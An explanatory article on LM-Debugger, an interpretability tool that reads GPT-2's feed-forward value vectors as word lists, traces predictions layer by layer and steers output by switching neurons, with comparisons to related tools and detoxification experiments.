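# LM-Debugger: reading and changing the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 through its vocabulary

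## How a feed-forward layer can be read as lists of words

LM-Debugger is an open-source, interactive tool for inspecting and changing the predictions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It translates some of the model's parameters into lists of words, shows which of these parameters contribute most to a given prediction, and lets the user switch them on or off. Geva, Caciularu and six colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and three Israeli universities released the tool in April 2022, and their paper, *LM-Debugger*, appeared that December among the system demonstrations of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The tool uses a translation method that some of these researchers had developed earlier, so how far a user can trust the word lists depends on that method.

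### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and estimates which token comes next. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model keeps one vector for each input token, called the hidden representation, and passes it through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The next larger version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

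Each layer changes the vector twice. Self-attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward layer (papers also call it an FFN or MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to what was already there. If x is the hidden representation that enters a feed-forward layer, the representation that leaves it is

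x̃ = x + FFN(x).

After the last layer the model turns the vector into a prediction by means of an output matrix E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary V and one column for each of the d numbers in the vector. Multiplying E by x gives every token w a score, the dot product of x with that token's row e_w. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become probabilities:

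p(w) = exp(e_w · x) / Σ_u exp(e_u · x).

The same multiplication can be done at earlier layers. In 2020 a writer using the name nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2, projecting the hidden representation at intermediate layers to the vocabulary as if it were the final one. The resulting guesses often made sense, and they moved towards the model's final prediction from layer to layer. The technique is called the "logit lens", after logits, the scores before the softmax.

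Reading intermediate layers through the vocabulary works only to the extent that they represent information in the same way as the last layer. Additive updates make this more likely, since a layer that adds little leaves most of the vector unchanged, but they do not guarantee it. The logit lens works comparatively well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other openly available models.

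### Keys and values

The logit lens shows the state of the vector between updates. To see what a feed-forward layer contributes, one has to open the layer itself, and there is a lot in it: feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Each consists of two matrices with a simple function f between them. Call the rows of the first matrix k_1, k_2 and so on, and the rows of the second v_1, v_2 and so on. Leaving out constant bias terms, the output of the layer is a sum:

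FFN(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = f(x · k_i).

Each term of this sum comes from one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector x and its key k_i, then applies f to get the coefficient m_i. In GPT-2, f is a function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The neuron then multiplies its value vector v_i by the coefficient and adds the product m_i v_i, called a sub-update, to the hidden representation. The coefficient depends on the input, but the value vector is fixed after training. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, so it has 36,864 value vectors.

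In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating this sum as a memory lookup, in which each key detects a pattern in the text so far and its value holds a distribution over the tokens likely to follow. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text, later nicknamed WikiLM. For each of 160 keys, ten per layer, they retrieved the 25 training passages that produced the highest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In higher layers, topics such as television shows became more common.

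The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by E, took the top token, and compared it with the token that came next in the passage that triggered the key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small share of neurons. One possible explanation they offered is that the lower layers do not operate in the same space as the output, in which case multiplying their values by E would not give meaningful tokens. They also found that a layer's output usually depends on many neurons together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

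### From a value vector to a list of words

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser test than a match with the next token. A value vector might favour a family of related tokens, in which case its top tokens should have something in common even if none of them comes next.

The derivation needs only the fact that matrix multiplication distributes over sums. Projecting the updated representation gives

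E(x + FFN(x)) = Ex + Σ_i m_i E v_i,

so each neuron adds its own separate amount to the score of each token. For token w that amount is m_i (e_w · v_i). The part in brackets, the static score, does not depend on the input, and one can compute it for all 50,257 tokens without running the model. Sorting the tokens by static score gives a list, and the top of that list is what LM-Debugger displays as the meaning of the value vector. The coefficient m_i then sets how strongly the list counts for the input at hand.

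Because the softmax exponentiates scores, an addition to a score becomes a multiplication of the token's weight:

p(w | x + m_i v_i) ∝ exp(e_w · x) · exp(e_w · m_i v_i).

Suppose a neuron fires with a coefficient of 9.79 (a number from a display in the LM-Debugger paper) and its value vector gives the token "coffee" a static score of 0.2. The sub-update adds 9.79 × 0.2, or about 1.96, to the score of "coffee", which multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by exp(1.96), or about 7.1. If "coffee" had a probability of 2% and all other scores stay the same, its probability rises to about 12.7%. This is a little less than 7.1 times 2% because the probabilities must still sum to one. The calculation ignores layer normalisation and the effects of later layers.

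Only differences between tokens matter in this calculation, so the prediction would not change if the neuron added 1.96 to every token. A token's probability rises when its factor exceeds the average factor over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. Geva and colleagues give a simpler rule, that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative score lowers it. This is a fair approximation as long as the most likely tokens receive scores near zero.

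Coefficients can also be negative, because GELU can output values slightly below zero. A negative coefficient reverses the effect of the list, so the neuron lowers the scores of the tokens at the top. Sub-updates with negative coefficients are sometimes among the ten largest in a layer of GPT-2.

The formulas above also leave out layer normalisation, which is a more serious omission. GPT-2 rescales the hidden representation before each attention and feed-forward step and again before the final projection. Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens of each value vector before and after normalising that vector. The overlap (the tokens in both lists as a share of those in either) averaged 64.5%, or about 23 or 24 shared tokens. Comparison with random vectors gave an overlap of about zero. The lists therefore stay fairly similar after normalisation. However, this check normalises each value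 vector separately, while the model normalises the whole accumulated sum, and some neurons work through their effect on that normalisation.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron in the last layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 whose weights were among the largest in the model, but whose value vector had almost no direct effect on any token's score. When they increased its activation, the hidden representation grew longer. The final normalisation then scaled the representation back down, which reduced the differences between token scores. The ranking of tokens hardly changed, but the model's predictions became less certain. A user would learn almost nothing about this neuron's function from its word list.

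### What annotators found in the lists

To test whether the lists mean anything to people, Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer of WikiLM (160 vectors) and of the 12-layer GPT-2 (120 vectors). They gave the top 30 tokens of each vector to graduate students in natural language processing. The students described any pattern that covered at least four of the 30 tokens and labelled it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs), with an extra label for names in WikiLM. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. Another had "which", "whose", "whom", "where" and "who".

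For comparison, the researchers generated random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. They also projected whole feed-forward outputs, without splitting these sums into their parts. The figures are the share of top tokens that fitted some concept.

| What the researchers projected | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
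| Value vectors, ignoring stopwords and punctuation | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs, ignoring stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

In both models, clearly more of the tokens fitted a pattern for value vectors than for random ones. The 37% for GPT-2 is a share of tokens, not of vectors with a clear meaning, and most of the words on a typical GPT-2 list fitted no pattern the students could name. People also find patterns in random lists, and a user who skims a list will do the same. In GPT-2, semantic concepts alone covered 24.9% of the tokens of real vectors and 4% of those of random ones, a ratio of about six, compared with a little over two for all concepts together.

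Geva and colleagues argue for working with single neurons because they conclude that a whole layer's output is less readable than the value vectors that add up to it. In GPT-2, this holds only if "stopwords and punctuation" is not counted as a concept. Excluding it is reasonable, since a list of commas and articles explains little, but when it is included, whole-layer outputs score higher than value vectors.

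In GPT-2, the students found concepts in all layers, covering between 20% and 65% of the tokens depending on the layer. This goes beyond the 2020 result, where values lined up with keys only in the upper layers. Some doubt remains about the lower layers, because a list can be coherent without correctly describing what the vector does there. An early sub-update becomes input to every later layer, and those layers may use it for something other than making the words on the list more likely. Geva and colleagues think the percentages are underestimates, since the annotators had to judge word fragments and rare words without context, at 8.5 minutes per vector. Polysemantic neurons, which take part in several unrelated concepts, are a further complication. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe them as the usual case in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*.

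### Promotion and suppression

If sub-updates raise some tokens and lower others, a token could reach first place because neurons raise it or because they lower its competitors. The 2020 paper leaned towards the second explanation. It found that when a feed-forward layer changed the top token, the new one was rarely the token the layer itself ranked highest, and it conjectured that the layer acts to "veto" the current top token. Two years later the method paper, "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space", reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

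Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 Wikipedia sentences through WikiLM and the 24-layer GPT-2 and studied two kinds of event. In a saturation event, a feed-forward update moves the model's final prediction into first place, where it stays. In an elimination event, an update pushes the top-ranked token below others, and the researchers used the largest such drop in each example. For both kinds, they recorded the scores that the layer's ten largest sub-updates gave to the promoted or demoted token, measuring size as the coefficient times the length of the value vector.

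In GPT-2, the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5 in saturation events, where a token rises, and 4.0 in elimination events, where a token falls. The mean scores were 1.3 and 0.1. The near-zero mean in elimination events suggests that a token loses the lead mainly because other tokens overtake it. If neurons directly suppressed leading tokens, that mean should be well below zero. WikiLM showed the same pattern with smaller maximum scores, 1.2 and 0.5. The same paper used this idea to make GPT-2's output less toxic by turning on neurons that promote harmless words.

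However, the ten largest sub-updates come from only 0.24% of a layer's neurons and typically supply about 5% of the summed size of all sub-updates. Randomly chosen sub-updates gave the promoted tokens in GPT-2 a mean score of only 0.01, but a layer has about 4,000 sub-updates. Taken at face value, that mean implies a total of roughly 40, compared with 13 from the ten largest. The experiment shows what the neurons with the largest sub-updates do, but leaves open whether the rest, in sum, promote or suppress these tokens.

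Geva and colleagues reported an exception in layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of WikiLM, where some dominant sub-updates gave the leading token strongly negative scores. They traced the extreme scores to a small set of similar value vectors, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2. Some of these vectors occur in all layers and favour common tokens such as stopwords. Others occur in the upper layers and favour very unlikely tokens, and the researchers suggested that these pass the prediction along without changing its top tokens.

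Later work found a larger role for suppression. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and read the bottom of each list as well as the top. In the lower half of the network they found neurons that fire for one to five particular tokens and almost nothing else, 5,351 of them in the largest model. One that detects "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and suppresses "weather" itself. Over 80% of these detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them. This clears away the current word rather than ruling out a candidate for the next one, and it can't be seen from the top of the list. They also found neurons that respond only to a token's position in the text, whose value vectors did not seem to hold any meaningful distribution over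 words.

The most direct correction comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who measured the shape of the score distribution for all neurons in five 24-layer GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. A neuron that strongly promotes a small set of tokens and has little effect on the rest produces a long positive tail, while one that suppresses a small set produces a long negative tail. Promoting neurons became steadily more common after the middle of the network, but at the very end the balance shifted abruptly towards suppressing neurons. Five models from the Pythia family showed largely the same pattern.

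These suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to fire when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues infer that promoting and suppressing neurons together form a kind of average, in which late suppression weakens predictions that earlier neurons made too strong. They therefore restate the 2022 claim, writing that late feed-forward layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts. The negative scores that the earlier experiment found in the last two layers fit this account well.

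Promotion still seems to be the stronger effect in some recent studies. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) split the activity of feed-forward layers into simpler features and projected them to the vocabulary. The tokens these features promoted were related to the concept under study, while the tokens they demoted were mostly uninterpretable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested a conjecture that late feed-forward layers suppress the wrong one of two answers. In the three layers with the main effect, the right answer's log-probability changed more than the wrong answer's, and no single layer produced the expected suppression. The experiment swapped the outputs of whole layers, so it cannot rule out that some neurons suppress the wrong answer but are outweighed by others in the same layer.

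For GPT-2, the 2022 claim therefore holds best in the middle of the network and worst in the last layers, where the words a neuron suppresses can matter more than those it promotes. By 2026, Avrahamy and colleagues, including Geva, were using both ends of the list to define vocabulary projection, with the highest scores marking the tokens a neuron promotes and the lowest marking those it suppresses.

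## Tracing a prediction and searching for a concept

LM-Debugger uses these word lists in two views. In the prediction view, the user enters a text and follows the model's prediction through the layers. In the exploration view, the user types a word and gets the value vectors that promote it, without running the model. Both views show the top of each list, so the user sees the words a vector promotes but not those it suppresses.

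### Installing the tool

Geva and colleagues provide the code and ready-made data files for GPT-2 medium (24 layers) and GPT-2 large (36 layers). The user writes a configuration file that names the model and the folder with its data. For other sizes of GPT-2, a script first computes the vocabulary projection of every value vector. The same script can optionally group similar vectors into clusters, which can take several hours. Another script loads the projections into Elasticsearch, a search engine. A Flask server then runs the model, a React web page displays the prediction view, and a Streamlit page displays the exploration view. Each view works without the other.

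In 2022 the Allen Institute hosted online demos for both models, according to InfoQ's *Allen Institute for AI Open-Sources AI Model Inspection Tool LM-Debugger* (2022). The repository is public on GitHub, where Geva's profile lists it as the official code. It has six commits and no packaged releases, and its instructions specify Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security updates in 2024.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), from Heidelberg University, extends LM-Debugger's interface. It keeps the trace, the search and the switches for single vectors, and adds methods for editing facts in the model's weights and a way to save a run to a file and reload it. It accepts other transformer models through a configuration file, and the paper demonstrates it on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B.

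### Reading a trace

When the user enters a text and clicks "Trace", the prediction view shows the top tokens before and after each layer's feed-forward update, along with ten dominant sub-updates for each layer. The view uses the logit lens to get the tokens and lists them from most to least probable. It lists the sub-updates from highest to lowest coefficient.

Each sub-update has a label, such as L17D4005, followed by its coefficient, such as 9.79. The number after L is the layer, and the number after D is the neuron's position in that layer. Both numbers start at zero, so L17D4005 is the 4,006th neuron of the 18th layer. In GPT-2 medium the labels run from L0D0 to L23D4095, for a total of 98,304 value vectors. Clicking a label opens the vector's list of top tokens, and the user can name the vector.

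Geva and colleagues demonstrate the view with the input "This book is for". The word "for" can introduce a purpose ("for reading") or a person ("for him"), and the model has to settle on a continuation that fits one of them. These are the top four tokens in four of the 24 layers:

| Layer | Before the feed-forward update | After the update | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | example, the, instance, purposes | example, the, instance, all | purpose |
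| 10 | the, sale, example, a | the, sale, a, example | purpose |
| 15 | sale, the, anyone, use | sale, anyone, the, ages | both |
| 20 | beginners, anyone, adults, sale | anyone, beginners, adults, readers | person |

Up to layer 11, the top tokens are mostly about purposes. Words for the book's audience start to appear from layer 12, and at layer 18 "sale" is no longer the top token. In the last layers, words for more specific readers, such as beginners and adults, rank higher.

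The sub-updates follow roughly the same course. An early one, L2D1855, promotes "instance". The senses mix in the middle layers, where L16D3026 promotes "readers" and L16D1662, in the same layer, promotes "sale" and "free". Later, L18D685 promotes "users" and L20D3643 promotes "people". Sorting the vectors by sense takes some judgement. Geva and colleagues count L12D659 under the purpose sense because of the token "buyers", although that word also refers to people.

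The table also shows that a single feed-forward update changes the top of the ranking very little. At layer 10 it only swaps "a" and "example". At layer 15 it moves "anyone" up one place and replaces "use" with "ages". The larger changes happen between the layers shown. "Anyone" enters the top four between layers 10 and 15, and "beginners" and "adults" enter between 15 and 20. Each of these stretches contains four feed-forward updates and five attention steps, so the four rows aren't enough to tell which kind of step was responsible.

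The full trace helps identify whether attention or a feed-forward layer introduced a token. A layer's "before" list already reflects that layer's attention step. If a token is missing from one layer's "after" list but present in the next layer's "before" list, attention brought it in. If it first appears in an "after" list, the feed-forward layer brought it in. But the trace only shows which neurons were active while the ranking changed. For this example, Geva and colleagues did not switch off any of the vectors to test whether the model would still arrive at the person sense.

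A token can also appear early for a shallow reason. When Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the text "The Space Needle is located in downtown", "Seattle" was among the top ten tokens by layer 3. When they reworded the text so that it no longer ended in "downtown", "Seattle" no longer appeared early. They suggest that the early layers had matched "downtown" with "Seattle". They tried only a few wordings, but rewording the input is an easy way to check any trace.

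Comparing two traces can reveal differences that don't show in the model's output. When GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, is given the text "Elon Musk was born in", the first South African token appears at layer 39, where "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", ranks eighth. "South" takes first place three layers later. Benz and colleagues then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make the model answer "Germany". The edit worked, but "Germany" was in first place from layer 24. They put the difference at 15 layers, counting from the first appearance of "Cape". It is 18 layers when counted from the point where "South" takes first place. Either way, the model reaches the edited fact much earlier than the one it learned in training, which suggests that the edit did not simply replace the old fact with a new one.

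### Searching for a concept

The exploration view starts from words instead of a text. It treats the top tokens of each value vector as a short document and ranks these documents against the user's query with BM25, a standard formula in document search. BM25 scores a document higher for each query word it contains, especially if few other documents contain that word. It also gives less weight to each repetition of a word and lowers the scores of long documents, but these adjustments matter little here because the token lists are all short.

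It therefore helps to enter several related words, because a single word may turn up by chance in a list with no theme, but three related words rarely appear together in one. Geva and colleagues searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer" and found two vectors with coherent lists, L10D3141 and L17D115.

The search matches words by spelling, so a query for "physician" will miss a list that contains only "doctor". It can also miss word fragments. The list of L14D2653 includes "prejud" and "obfusc", which a search for "prejudice" and "obfuscate" would not match. BM25 also ignores word order, so the token with the highest static score counts no more than the last one on the list. Because the index holds only top tokens, a search for calendar years will not find the neurons in the last layers that suppress them.

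Clusters solve part of this problem, because they compare the vectors themselves. The distance between two value vectors is

distance(v_i, v_j) = 1 − cos(v_i, v_j),

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The clustering begins with every vector on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. For GPT-2 medium this involves about 4.8 billion pairs of vectors, which helps explain why the step takes hours. In the paper that introduced the method, Geva and colleagues settled on 10,000 clusters, or just under ten vectors in each on average. They tried five settings between 300 and 30,000 and chose by looking at the results, so the boundaries of a cluster are partly a matter of taste.

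In LM-Debugger, a user who has found one relevant vector can open its cluster to see a random sample of the vectors in it and a word cloud of their top tokens. The cluster can include vectors that promote related words but not the one the user typed. Vectors that suppress the concept won't appear there, because they point the other way and end up in other clusters. The clustering distance also ignores vector length, so a cluster can contain both strong and weak vectors for the same concept.

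To find out why the model produced a particular word, it makes sense to start with the trace, because it shows only neurons that were active on that text. Some of those neurons may matter for few other sentences. A search is a better start for influencing many different texts, because it covers all the layers and does not depend on one input. However, a vector with a coherent list of tokens may rarely be active on the texts the user cares about. Tracing a few of those texts will show whether the vectors from the search appear among the dominant sub-updates.

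### What a trace leaves out

A trace shows only ten of the 4,096 sub-updates in each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 medium. Even the ten largest typically account for about 5% of the summed size of all the sub-updates in a layer, although Geva and colleagues measured more than 10% in some layers, including the first layer of GPT-2.

The trace may show more than 5% of what the layer does, because sub-updates point in different directions and partly cancel out. Suppose they all pointed in unrelated directions, and that the ten large ones were equally long, as were the 4,086 small ones. The ten would combine into a vector about 1.6% as long as the summed length of all the sub-updates, and the rest into one of about 1.5%, so the trace would show roughly half of the update. If all the sub-updates pointed the same way, the hidden ones would outweigh the visible ones by 19 to 1. The 5% figure is consistent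 with both cases. However, the random sample of sub-updates in the promotion experiment suggested that the small ones together push considerably towards the winning token, so a user can't assume that they cancel.

The ten sub-updates in a trace may not be the ten largest. LM-Debugger sorts them by coefficient, and Benz and colleagues describe the selection as a ranking by activation value, which leaves out the length of the value vector. Sorting by coefficient puts a neuron with a coefficient of 4 and a value vector of length 1 ahead of one with a coefficient of 3 and a vector of length 2, even though the first adds a sub-update of size 4 and the second adds one of size 6.

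GELU never returns a value below about −0.17, so a neuron with a negative coefficient can make one of the largest contributions only if its value vector is very long or all the coefficients in its layer are small. Some neurons in GPT-2 do make such contributions, but sorting from the highest coefficient to the lowest puts them near the bottom.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, built at Meta, that ranks neurons by how much they contributed to the update rather than by how strongly they fired. It starts at the prediction and works backwards, keeping only the attention connections and feed-forward layers whose contribution exceeds a threshold that the user sets. Clicking on a feed-forward layer lists the neurons that contributed most. The user can then see which tokens a neuron promotes and, unlike in LM-Debugger, which tokens it suppresses.

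The LM Transparency Tool runs GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and it can load other models through TransformerLens, a library for recording a model's internal values. Tufanov and colleagues tested it with models of up to 30 billion parameters. They calculate contributions from a single run of the model, which they say is about 100 times faster than swapping internal values and rerunning it. These contributions are estimates, because the tool doesn't remove a neuron to see what changes. Their paper doesn't describe interventions or a keyword search, so the tool is better suited to explaining one prediction than to finding every vector for a concept.

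The largest omission in LM-Debugger's trace is attention, through which the model gets all its information from earlier tokens. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) draw one run of the model as a graph that includes the attention heads, which each fetch information from earlier tokens. They label each node with its top token and colour it by how highly the node ranks the final prediction.

For the text "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention step in GPT-2 raises the probability of "Tokyo" from below 1% to 25%. In the graph, the labels on the two largest heads at that step are "cities", "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts. An LM-Debugger trace would show "Tokyo" jumping up the ranking between two layers, but no neuron that explains the jump.

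Katz and Belinkov also tried a sentence in which GPT-2 small must complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had used interventions to identify heads that copy the name and heads that suppress it. The graph showed the same heads in the same roles, which is some evidence that its labels reflect what the components do.

In each of the layers they numbered 18 to 23 in GPT-2 medium, they found at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active on more than 85% of prompts. These neurons have long value vectors and spread their scores widely, and some give high scores to function words such as "the". If a vector often appears in LM-Debugger traces of unrelated texts, a reader can probably learn little from it about any one of them.

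Katz and Belinkov also examined layer normalisation, which LM-Debugger ignores. They compared the top tokens before and after the normalisation that precedes the feed-forward layer. In all four layers for which they list results, "the" topped the list of tokens that lost probability. The "before" list in a trace therefore does not exactly match the feed-forward layer's input. In the "This book is for" example, "the" may affect the neurons less than its high rank suggests.

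VISIT supports GPT-2 from small to XL, as well as GPT-J, which has about 6 billion parameters. It selects neurons by the absolute value of their activation, so it can show those with negative coefficients, but it still hides the less active ones. Katz and Belinkov warn that hiding neurons can lead to wrong conclusions, and their tool has no interventions for testing those conclusions.

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, add such a test. Their tool displays the top token for every layer and position as a heatmap, and a second diagram shows how much attention and feed-forward layers add along the way. The user can then replace part of a hidden representation h with the vector of a chosen token:

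h_new = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old),

where e_old and e_new are the normalised vectors of the old and the new token. The dot product measures how much of the old token h contains, and the formula adds the new token in the same amount.

Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral 7B Instruct to reverse the number 13843234. The model wrote 43234381, with a 3 and an 8 in the wrong order. The heatmap showed that the feed-forward layer four from the end had favoured the correct 8, but the final prediction was still 3. When they injected an 8 at that position, the model put the two digits in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end.

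The injection shows that changing the hidden representation can correct the digit, but not that the model went wrong because it lost the earlier 8. The diagram offers little support for that explanation, since it put the layer's contribution at 1.7%, against at least 1.8% for nearby layers. These percentages depend on the lengths of the vectors, so they measure the size of an update, not whether it helped.

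InTraVisTo can handle models such as Mistral and Llama, which use separate matrices to read tokens in and to predict them. By default it blends the two according to depth, so a quarter of the way up, the blend is three-quarters input matrix and one-quarter output matrix. However, it decodes each feed-forward update as a whole, so a user can see that a layer pushed the prediction towards the 8 but not which of its neurons were responsible.

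## Changing what the model writes by switching value vectors on or off

A trace or a search gives the user a list of value vectors that may matter for a prediction. To test whether one affects the output, the user can set its coefficient by hand and rerun the model.

### The two settings

In LM-Debugger, the user enters a vector's label in a panel, or clicks the arrow next to it in the trace, and chooses "on" or "off". "Off" sets the vector's coefficient to zero, so it adds nothing. "On" sets it to the coefficient of the most dominant sub-update in the same layer. All the interventions in the panel apply together throughout the generation.

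Switching value vectors on or off leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to Geva and colleagues, it only changes how strongly the information the model already encodes shows up in its predictions. Clearing the panel restores the original behaviour, which is not true of a weight edit such as ROME.

Switching a neuron on can have a much larger effect than switching it off. Suppose the highest coefficient in a layer is 9.79, and a neuron with a coefficient of 0.5 gives "software" a static score of 0.2. Switching the neuron on adds (9.79 − 0.5) × 0.2, or about 1.86, to the score of "software", which multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by about 6.4. Switching it off subtracts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which lowers the weight by about 10%. Switching off a neuron whose coefficient is already close to zero has almost no effect.

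Geva and colleagues mostly switch vectors on, but for a different reason. They found that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words, so the natural way to displace a word is to promote its competitors. The vectors in their LM-Debugger demonstrations all lie between L10 and L20, outside the last two layers, where that finding is weakest.

### Changing an occupation and a restaurant review

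Given the text "My wife is working as a", GPT-2 ranks "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress" highest. Geva and colleagues wanted to move the prediction towards software engineering, which people associate less with women. Their keyword search had found the value vectors L10D3141 and L17D115. When they switched both on, the top tokens became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

The LM-Debugger paper says the intervention involves 0.002% of the network's vectors. That is correct (2 of 98,304), but it makes the change sound smaller than it is. Both neurons fire at the maximum for their layers, and L10D3141 is in the 11th of 24 layers, so 13 more layers process what it adds and may amplify it.

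The example shows that two vectors can bring software words to the top for this prompt, but not that the model has stopped associating wives with nursing. The intervention does not depend on the word "wife", so it would probably also promote software words after "My husband is working as a", and perhaps in sentences unrelated to jobs. Geva and colleagues report only this one prompt.

In their second demonstration, they try to control the sentiment of whole phrases. They searched for "spacious, superb, delicious" and for "terrible, mediocre, boring", took one vector from each search and added others from its cluster. This gave five positive vectors, such as L15D74 ("superb", "marvelous", "terrific"), and six negative ones, such as L11D4 ("lousy", "dull", "mediocre"). They then gave GPT-2 the openings of four Yelp reviews and had it add ten tokens to each, first with no intervention, then with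 all the positive vectors on, and then with all the negative ones on.

The results are mixed, though Geva and colleagues consider the intervention successful in every example. The positive vectors worked well on two prompts. After "I have been to this restaurant twice and", the unchanged model described being disappointed both times, while the steered one wrote "have been served excellent food and good service". After "Place was", a neutral continuation became "good, good food, good staff, good people". But on the breakfast prompt, the unchanged model had already written "had a great time", and the positive vectors turned this into the less enthusiastic "have a good team of people who are able to".

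Switching on the negative vectors didn't clearly work in any of the four examples. Two of the continuations were already negative without them. In the third, the steered model wrote that the place was "too far for us to get lost", which is hard to read as an opinion. In the fourth, it wrote that the diners "were too heavy for the wrong type of food". This sounds negative, but it isn't a sensible complaint about a breakfast.

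The demonstration has no sentiment classifier, no measure of fluency and no comparison with other vectors. Ten tokens are also too few to show whether the text becomes incoherent later, which matters because the vectors stay on throughout generation. The demonstration is best seen as an example of how to use the tool.

### A measured test on toxic text

The 2022 paper that introduced the method provides better evidence. Geva and colleagues searched GPT-2's word lists for harmless concepts and picked ten vectors by hand, with top tokens such as "safe", "peaceful", "respectful" and "thanks". The search took less than five minutes, and they did not try to optimise the choice. They set all ten coefficients to 3 and ran the model on 1,225 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, chosen because they tend to produce extremely toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated toxicity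 rater, scored each 20-token continuation, and a score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

They compared the result with two other methods. Self-debiasing adds text to the prompt to encourage toxic language, records which tokens become more likely, and then makes those tokens less likely in the real output. A word filter blocks a list of banned words. They also tried ten automatically chosen vectors.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
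|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten automatically chosen vectors | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not given |

The hand-picked vectors cut the share of toxic continuations by 47%, more than any other method in the table. They also reduced all five narrower attributes that Perspective API rates, by between 40% for sexually explicit text and 63% for threats.

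The intervention also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, from 21.7 to 25.3. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next tokens, so this mean fell from about 4.6% to 4.0%. Self-debiasing removed less toxicity but also raised perplexity less. The table reports each method at only one strength, so we can't tell from it which would remove more toxicity at equal perplexity.

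Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, follow the same procedure and describe the measure as perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Their figure for unchanged GPT-2 is also 21.7. The measure therefore shows how much the intervention disturbs the prediction of ordinary prose, but not whether the steered continuations made sense. The toxicity score doesn't measure that either, since a model could get an excellent score by answering every hostile prompt with a string of thanks.

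The automatically chosen vectors serve as a rough control for the manually chosen ones. Geva and colleagues scored the top 30 tokens of every vector with Perspective API and drew ten vectors at random from those that scored below 0.1. These ten reduced toxicity by 5.8 percentage points, about a fifth of the 27.7 points achieved by the manually chosen vectors, but they raised perplexity by 2.1, more than half of the 3.6 caused by the manual set. Much of the rise in perplexity seems to come from forcing any ten neurons to fire, while most of the reduction in toxicity depends on which ten are chosen.

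A value vector evidently needs more than an inoffensive word list to be effective. A list of measurement units would pass the automatic check, but "kilograms" is unlikely to replace an insult in the middle of a sentence, while "respectful" or "thanks" might. This could explain why picking vectors by hand worked better, though the experiment compares only one set of each kind, and another person might have picked ten less effective vectors.

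### Switching toxic vectors off

A more obvious approach is to find the neurons that promote toxic words and switch them off. Duan, Yin and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 medium and a small Qwen3 model in *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026). They trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the hidden representation that separates toxic from harmless text, then ranked the value vectors by how closely they pointed in that direction. Setting the coefficients of the 500 most toxic vectors to zero lowered the average toxicity score (on a 0–1 scale) by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. They attribute this to the remaining vectors, which can still add up to a toxic output.

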